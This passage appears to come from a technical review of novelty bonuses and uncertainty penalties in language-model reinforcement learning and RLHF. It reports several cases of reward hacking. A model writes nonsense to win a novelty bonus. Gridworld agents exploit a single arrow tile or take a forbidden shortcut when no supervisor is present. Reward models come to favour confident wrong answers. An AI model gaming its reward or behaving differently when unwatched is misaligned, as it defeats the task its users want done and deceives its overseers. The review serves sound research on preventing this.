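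In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) countered this loss with a bonus based on hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The bonus is large when an answer's hidden states differ from those of the other answers in its group. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, a model trained with the bonus was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO was within 256.

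### A capped bonus for surprise

*CDE* measures novelty by how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The bonus for an answer of T tokens is the average surprise:

b = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | the problem and all earlier tokens)

The training reward is then

r = r_task + ω·min(|r_task|/κ, α·b)

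The main GRPO experiment used κ = 3 and α = 1, so at ω = 1 the bonus is at most a third the size of the task reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, an answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of about 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.7 reaches the cap of 0.33.

| Answer | Model was confident | Model was less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.11 | 1.33 |
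| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.67 |

Training therefore favours right answers that the model was unsure of and punishes confident mistakes most. Wrong answers also receive the bonus, but the cap keeps their reward below that of every right answer.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for 300 steps. The bonus raised its average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, but the set has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems.

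The gain depended on removing the bonus in time. With a constant bonus weight, the average stayed at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

A second version used PPO and rewarded disagreement among several estimates of an answer's value. With 16 estimates, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. This version needed no schedule because the disagreement shrank during training. The team also tried visit counts, but their method of grouping similar answers put most answers into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts did not distinguish unusual answers from common ones.

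The surprise bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whereas under plain GRPO it gradually became equally confident in both. The bonus therefore has a small safety benefit, since a user or a monitoring program can treat low confidence as a warning.

### Paying only for correct answers

A stricter safeguard is to pay nothing for novelty in a wrong answer. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, used a small separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then compared it with recent correct answers to the same problem and with the other answers in its group:

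b = 1 − (similarity to the most similar of these answers) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

A_final = A + γ·b

They add the bonus to the GRPO score A instead of the reward. Suppose four answers are all correct and have novelty values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If γ·b were part of the reward, GRPO would give the first three a score of −0.6 and the last 1.7, however small γ was, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ. Training would then discourage three correct answers. With the bonus added afterwards and γ = 1, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so training encourages all four answers and favors the most novel one.

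A second technique applies when every answer to a problem is wrong. The model continues from the partial solution it wrote with the lowest average uncertainty about the next token. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B after 250 training steps.

| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right in at least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| With novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
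| With restarts from partial solutions | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| With both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus and restarts worked better together, much as curiosity and caution did in some of the simulated agents. Restarts alone narrowed the range of solutions, but the novelty bonus supplied more varied partial solutions to restart from. But low uncertainty only determines where the model restarts and is not part of the reward.

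A large bonus weight, γ, still reduced accuracy when only correct answers earned the novelty bonus. With both techniques in use, raising γ from 1 to 5 cut single-attempt accuracy from 52.0% to 41.6%, well below plain GRPO. Measuring novelty by the model's own surprise instead of by similarity of meaning reduced success in 16 attempts from 73.2% to 67.9%.

### Surprise measured by a frozen model

If a model's own probabilities define surprise, a new method stops being surprising once the model has learned it. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, avoided this by measuring surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their answers could run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over the whole answer barely differed from one answer to the next. They averaged only the 100 most surprising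 tokens to get a score s, and then compared it with the scores of other right answers to the same problem:

z = (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s), limited to between −2 and 2

r = r_task + 0.1·z if the answer is right, and r_task if it is wrong

The term therefore raises or lowers the reward for a right answer by at most 0.2. It lowers the reward when the answer is unusually conventional.

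The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, on logic puzzles only and tested it on maths. They first taught it to imitate a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with or without the bonus. The original model solved 16% of the 100 OlymMATH-Hard problems within 32 attempts. This rose to 23% after imitation, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% after reinforcement learning with the bonus. Single-attempt accuracy barely differed, at 2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it.

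The bonus model solved 16 problems that the ordinary one missed, and missed nine that the ordinary one solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The 36% also comes from the point in training at which the bonus model did best on maths, so it may overstate its performance. On the training puzzles, the bonus model scored lower than the ordinary one on two of the four types (46% against 79.5% on one of them) and higher on the other two.

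Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model propose tentative ideas on the maths problems 70% less often than after imitation training, and abandon a line of reasoning 80% less often. The novelty bonus restored much of this behaviour. This may explain some of the extra solutions, but only three of the 24 successful answers to the 16 newly solved problems contained the patterns that the team treated as signs of recovery from a mistake.

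### When the bonus makes the model worse

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found no such benefit from adding novelty directly to the reward. They started from DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and changed the reward to

r = r_correct + λ·b·(1 if right, 0 if wrong) + r_length

Here r_correct is 1 or −1, and r_length is a penalty of up to 1 for answers close to the length limit. The bonus b is an RND error calculated from the model's hidden states, and λ was 0.5 in the main comparison.

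They restricted the bonus to correct answers because giving it for every answer made training unstable. The model could raise its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage", a form of reward hacking caused by the bonus itself. For example, without the restriction, a correct answer with b = 0.5 would score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while nonsense with b = 5 would score −1 + 2.5 = 1.5. Strange text is easier to produce than a new proof, so training would favour the nonsense. *CDE* instead prevents this with a cap that limits how much any wrong answer can gain.

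Even with the restriction, the bonus slightly lowered accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.63% on a single attempt across five maths benchmarks with plain DAPO and 45.08% with the bonus. Two other models lost about 0.4 points each. The success rate within 64 attempts also fell slightly for all three models.

The answers did become more varied. On AIME 2024, the average number of different final answers in 64 attempts at a problem rose from 8.50 to 9.39. But each problem has only one right answer, so the additional answers were mostly wrong. The model also used a wider range of phrases, which it can do without finding a new method.

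The bonus also lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to below those of the original model. Punjwani and Goldblum describe the losses as modest, but argue that the reward doesn't measure them, because a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still solve maths problems. They expect that longer training with a direct bonus could do more harm, but did not test this.

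It is unclear why this bonus failed when the one in *ExTra* raised the accuracy of the same Qwen3-1.7B model by four points. Hu and colleagues compared each answer with others to the same problem, whereas the RND predictor learned from answers to all problems, so an answer could seem new because of its topic or style. Hu and colleagues also trained on about 768,000 answers, 40 times as many as Punjwani and Goldblum, whose bonus may have needed more training to help. A bonus may also slow learning at first, as in *CDE*, where models with a bonus initially improved more slowly than models without one. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Punjwani and Goldblum tested these explanations.

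### A separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum's solution was to give the bonus to a model that nobody would use afterwards. This resembles the approach in the theory section of training one policy to explore and another to perform the task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the starting model and train the copy, called the explorer, with the novelty bonus.
2. Keep only those of its solutions that are right, finish within a length limit and contain no repetitive loops. For each problem, keep the shortest of these, up to 500 solutions in total.
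3. Train a second copy, called the student, to imitate the selected solutions.
4. Train the student with ordinary RLVR, without a novelty bonus.

The student can then become the starting model for another round. Several explorers can also work in parallel and pool their solutions. Over four rounds, the team lowered λ from 0.75 to 0.25.

For a fair comparison, the procedure and plain DAPO had the same budget of 300 reinforcement learning updates, each based on 16 answers to each of four problems. The explorers shared 200 updates and the student used 100. With four rounds and three explorers, for example, each explorer had 16 or 17 updates per round and the student had 25. The table gives average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks.

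| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, one attempt | Qwen3-1.7B, 64 attempts | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Ministral-3-3B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42% | 73.82% | 61.06% | 27.95% |
| DAPO | 45.63% | 74.64% | 62.58% | 29.63% |
| DAPO with bonus | 45.08% | 74.43% | 62.20% | 29.21% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.28% | 76.24% | 63.64% | 30.90% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.93% | 77.83% | 64.69% | 32.16% |
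| Explorers and student, several rounds | 51.81% | 83.04% | 66.50% | 34.76% |

The student gained on both measures without losing general abilities. The student and the DAPO models are not exactly matched, because the budget excludes the imitation step and the student used a lower learning rate. But extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since a single round beat DAPO even when DAPO had four times as many updates.

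On AIME 2024, both filtering and the final RLVR stage were needed to beat DAPO. Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.76% after one full round, compared with 50.05% for DAPO, but only 49.79% without the filter and 49.84% without the final RLVR stage. Both ablations kept the novelty bonus, so they don't show how much of the gain came from curiosity and how much from imitating short, correct solutions. The type of bonus also made some difference. Two alternatives to RND reached averages of 47.37% and 48.06% after one round, the first barely above the longer DAPO run.

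The explorers' outputs became far more varied but often less accurate. Their written reasoning also tended to support their final answers less well, although this effect was mild by the last round. The students avoided most of these problems. These results are a reason not to give the bonus to the model people will use, especially where they rely on its reasoning to check its answers.

### A search agent with a small bonus

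A bonus also failed to help in a small test with a language model. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a set of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The hardest questions required two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality.

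The task reward was 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise. One version added 0.1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The table shows the share of 100 two-step questions that each agent answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Agent | Training steps | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 77% |
| Task reward only | 850 | 78% |
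| Task reward only | 1,000 | 81% |
| Task reward and bonus | 700 | 78% |

A memory conflict on a shared computer stopped the bonus run early, and Zhai and colleagues call its result indicative, not definitive. The ordinary agent had also reached only 78% at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole difference.

There are still reasons to doubt that this bonus would have helped much. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question, so it needed little extra incentive to vary them. The bonus also worked against the task, because two attempts that both retrieved exactly the two useful paragraphs earned no bonus, while an attempt that retrieved an unusual set of irrelevant paragraphs earned one. At a weight of 0.1, the bonus could not outweigh the reward for a right answer, but it could affect which wrong answers the model learned to prefer.

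### Exploration and reward hacking

In the maths experiments, the program's check is close to what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao studied tasks in which the reward and the designer's goal differ in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In some of these environments, a hidden score measures what the designer wants, while the agent sees and learns from a different reward.

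Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and taking it reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25. The models showed no such gap before training, so training on the observed reward produced it.

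Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the models explore more:

- **Prompts.** They told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first, but then found the shortcut and settled on it.
- **Entropy bonus.** With a weight of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits as before. With a weight of 0.1, training broke down and the models produced incoherent text.

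An entropy bonus makes each token less predictable, but completing a lap requires a series of consistent moves. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still choose the same action. Giving the model a longer record of its past moves did not help either, nor did scoring individual steps during training.

More exploration might not have fixed either of these failures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe them as a lack of exploration. In Boat Race, a much larger model completed laps almost perfectly without any training on the task, but its observed reward was only about 24, compared with about 22 for stepping back and forth. A model that had discovered laps would therefore have gained little observed reward by switching to them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut is quicker and carries no penalty when nobody is watching, so the observed reward would still favor it even after a model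 had explored both routes. A novelty bonus restricted to successful attempts would have the same problem, because the shortcut counts as a success under the observed reward.

Poor exploration can itself also be unsafe. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and the reward already reflects this. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal. Every step cost a point, so ending the episode quickly in the water scored better than wandering without finding the goal, and training reinforced the mistake. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not. The entropy bonus made no difference here either. Çağatan and Zhao did not test RND or the other novelty bonuses above, so their results don't rule out that one of these would help.

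### Models that companies release

The experiments in this section used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they do not show whether any released frontier model had a novelty bonus or an uncertainty penalty in its training reward. Çağatan and Zhao say that the training recipes of the frontier models they tested are proprietary but typically include reinforcement learning on code and maths.

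Part of the explorer-and-student procedure has a published precedent. According to Punjwani and Goldblum, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 trained their base model on correct solutions from an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning, and then applied reinforcement learning again. Punjwani and Goldblum differ by training the earlier model specifically to explore.

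## Language models with uncertainty penalties

A program can check a maths answer, but not whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is useful. For such tasks, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula turns the scores r of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

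A 1-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a 3-point lead to 95%. Developers can then train the language model to earn high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also leave the model unchanged, have it write n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n selection.

The reward model learns from a fixed set of judgements, so its scores can be badly wrong for kinds of answer that people never judged. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem, and researchers have tried to address it in both settings by adding a penalty where the score is uncertain.

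### Why a rising score can mean worse answers

Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers sensibly but gives its highest scores to a rare kind of long, confident, wrong answer, which the language model writes once in 200 attempts. If the highest-scoring of 4 candidates is chosen, there is only a 2% chance that it is one of these wrong answers, so it is usually the best ordinary answer. With 512 candidates, the chance is 92%. Quality therefore rises with the number of candidates at first and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Training can also cause it by making the overrated answers more common.

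In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect without human judges. They treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. If every answer has become ten times as likely, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell.

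How far optimisation can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting model cannot exceed

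σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the ceiling is 3.9σ. Raising K above 7.6 does not raise this ceiling, and it risks over-optimisation. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to about 4.9σ.

A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The ceiling applies to any way of using the comparisons, including an ensemble with a penalty, so although a penalty can stop quality from falling in this theoretical model, it can't make up for missing data.

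### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest score from any member
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a suspicious answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. Its mean score is 1.4, its worst-case score is −1, and its variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.68. If all ten members give a plain answer a score of 1, that answer scores 1 on all three measures. The suspicious answer therefore ranks higher on the mean, but the plain answer ranks higher on both penalised scores.

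The team used a gold model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth and a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels because human judges often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, neither penalised score led to over-optimisation, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded those of single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

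Over-optimisation was harder to prevent during PPO training, where the uncertainty penalties reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to have a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can reveal an error only if some member of the ensemble doesn't make it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced. They disagreed more when their pretraining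 seeds differed.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's in 90% of cases when selection used the plain mean of a separately pretrained ensemble's scores, 87.3% when the ensemble shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The plain mean usually did at least as well as scores penalised for disagreement, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

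Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers in list form to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. All the members gave these outputs high scores, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

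These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, possibly because the type of error is different. Randomly flipped labels tend to mislead each member of an ensemble differently, which the ensemble can detect, but a habit that slightly raises human ratings, such as writing longer answers, biases all the members in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where optimisation takes the language model.

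### When the form of the penalty matters

Researchers disagree about which penalty is best. Eisenstein and colleagues found the worst-case penalty inferior to the alternatives overall, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers it, describing it as simpler and better suited to reducing epistemic uncertainty. The ensembling method in the 2024 paper saves computation by giving one shared network several small output layers instead of training separate reward models.

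Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three combination rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. An imagined adversary may shift this distribution towards low rewards but pays β times the KL divergence of the shift. The resulting score is

r_cautious = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

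When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, the score becomes the worst case. If the distribution is a bell curve, the score is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). A parallel derivation without the adversary gives the mean plus variance/(2β), so the same uncertainty can again be a bonus or a penalty.

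The table applies the formula to the suspicious answer above, which eight members scored 2 and two scored −1.

| β | Exact cautious score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The choice of penalty hardly matters when β is large. At β = 0.2, however, the variance penalty gives a score well below −1, although no member scored the answer that low. The choice therefore matters most when β is small and a few members score the answer far below the rest. The worst-case penalty uses only the lowest score, so one badly trained member can cause a good answer to be rejected.

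Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for ordinary ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the exact shape of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their theory allows separate β values for the adversary and for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, but they suggest using the same value for both, which removes the need to tune λ. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in their PPO experiments, λ would be 50. Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments.

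None of these formulas can correct an error that the whole ensemble shares, because they all give the same score when the members agree.

### Recent training studies

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used uncertainty to limit how far training can move the model, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Their version of PPO maximises

r − σ² · log(new probability / old probability)

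where σ² is the variance of the reward estimate for that answer. Doubling an answer's probability costs 0.07 if the variance is 0.1 and 2.8 if the variance is 4. The model can therefore move freely towards answers with reliable scores but stays close to its old behaviour elsewhere.

The team trained 80 models with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings. For GPT-2, the reward came from ten reward models, and a larger reward model supplied the true score. In the other settings, a commercial or open language model gave each text a range of plausible scores for its aesthetic value. Training used a random score from the range, and the midpoint was treated as the true score. The table shows how often the trained model was worse than the starting model.

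| Language model | Source of reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Average true reward was about the same with both methods, but the new method gave more predictable results, with variance between runs 2.5 to 9 times smaller. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant. But with 80 runs per method, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.19 to 0.24 for the three smallest reductions, so these could easily be due to chance.

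The setup also makes the problem easier than real reward hacking. In six of the seven settings, the training score was right on average by design, so there was no systematic error for the language model to exploit. Only the GPT-2 setting had a separate judge.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method, trains a language model directly on preference data without a reward model, but it can also over-optimise. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and favour answers to which all the models assign high probability. Suppose two models give answer A probabilities of 60% and 5%, and both give answer B 30%. Ignoring a correction term, the combined model is six times as likely to choose B as A.

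This method, PEPO, consistently beat DPO with language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and did well with one of 34 billion. Exact sampling takes longer when the ensemble's models have few likely answers in common. Training these models on separate data should make their errors more varied, but they all start from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of this kind are less robust.

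Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what helps to predict human preferences. During training, they penalise the language model for answers that are far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space, relative to how much those answers usually vary in that direction. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers were clear outliers. GPT-4 preferred answers from models trained with the penalty to answers from models trained without it.

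An unfamiliarity penalty can work even when all reward models agree on a wrong score. But it may miss a gradual change in how often the model gives a common type of answer. For example, if 8% of ordinary answers are lists, a single list is not an outlier, so a penalty on individual answers might not stop the share of lists from rising to 50%.

### Turning curiosity into caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned a curiosity signal into a penalty on unfamiliar answers. Their method resembles RND, but the fixed target is a layer inside the reward model instead of a random network. They trained a small predictor to reproduce that layer's output on typical answers from the language model. The predictor's error u is large for unusual answers, and selection uses

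score = r − λ·u

This is a lower confidence bound, like those in the theory section, although nothing guarantees that λ·u is at least as large as the reward model's error.

The language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each problem. The predictor had trained only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates, then the best accuracy with any number of candidates.

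| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (best 79.3%) | 8.5% (best 11.5%) | 1.7% (best 17.3%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (best 82.6%) | 10.1% (best 12.3%) | 11.0% (best 18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (best 81.3%) | 11.9% (best 13.6%) | 22.1% (best 22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, selecting answers by the reward model's scores was worse than picking at random. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would not have depended on the number of candidates. Instead it fell to 1.7%, which means that the highest-scoring answers were nearly always wrong, even though many of the candidates were right. Picking the most typical answer without the reward model gave 22.1% accuracy, and adding the model's scores back halved it.

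The penalty alone also did better than a single unselected answer. With one candidate, every method returns the same answer, so single-answer accuracy on BigBench-Hard cannot have been much above 17.3%, the reward model's best result. Typical answers to these problems were therefore right more often than the average answer, but this would not hold where the language model's usual answer is wrong.

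Part of the gain may come from format. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the required ending. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a short, correct answer with the right ending from 976th to first. The predictor had learned what answers usually look like but had no information about which ones were correct.

Ordinary RND did worse than a penalty based on the reward model's own features. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, at the best weight for each method, accuracy was 74.9% with RND and 81.0% with the reward model's features, compared with 71.2% with no penalty. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the difference to the reward model's features reflecting properties that affect its score. A random network's features need not reflect anything that matters for the task, so a misleading answer can have features similar to those of familiar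 answers.

A larger predictor network had about half the error of a smaller one (0.127 against 0.242) but lower final accuracy (80.2% against 82.2%), probably because it also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers.

All these results come from selecting outputs without changing the language model. Yu, Wu and Block did not test their penalty in training, where a model has more opportunity to exploit the penalty's errors. Choosing the best of 512 answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most log 512 − 511/512, or about 5.2. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs exceeded 150, although they estimated the divergence differently.

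### Caution about scores and caution about actions

In these language-model studies, "caution" means distrusting a high score that rests on little evidence. In everyday use, it means holding back from doing harm, for example by asking before deleting files. But an uncertainty penalty will not discourage an assistant from deleting files without asking if this reliably earns high scores, just as it did not keep the delivery robot in the theory section out of the crowded hall. If asking for permission is rare, a penalty on unfamiliar answers may even discourage asking. Miao and colleagues list overcautious answers as a symptom of reward hacking, so less reward hacking can mean fewer refusals.

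To test whether training with an uncertainty penalty makes an agent more restrained, a study would give the agent tools that can cause irreversible damage. It would then count harmful actions, requests for permission and completed tasks, with and without the penalty. Accuracy on maths problems and the preferences of a larger reward model can't replace these counts.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, comes closer, but with simulated agents instead of language models. The agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that pay 4 points on every visit, although the designer wants the agent to avoid them. The method divides the estimated value μ of each action by a measure of uncertainty:

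score = μ / (1 + λ(0.5·σ_m + 0.5·σ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human judges. With λ = 2 and both disagreements equal to 1, an action with an estimated value of 4 scores 1.33.

On a 10 × 10 grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274. The agent's mean reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of this drop is intended, because the standard agent earned its reward by returning to the traps. But an agent that went straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so this agent also seems to fall well short on the intended task.

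The simulated judges also made the traps easy to recognise, because one judge's ratings varied five times as much at traps as elsewhere. In a test on a smaller grid with one trap, visits to the trap fell from 16.2 per episode to 4 when the discount used only the disagreement among value estimates, and to about zero when it also used the human disagreement. Real judges may all be misled by the same answer, and their ratings would then show little disagreement.

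Another drawback of dividing by uncertainty is that it lowers an uncertain action's score only if the estimated value is positive. With the same uncertainty, an action with an estimated value of −4 would score −1.33, so the agent would prefer it to an equally harmful action whose result it could predict. Subtracting the penalty, as in the reward blend, lowers the score whether the estimated value is positive or negative.
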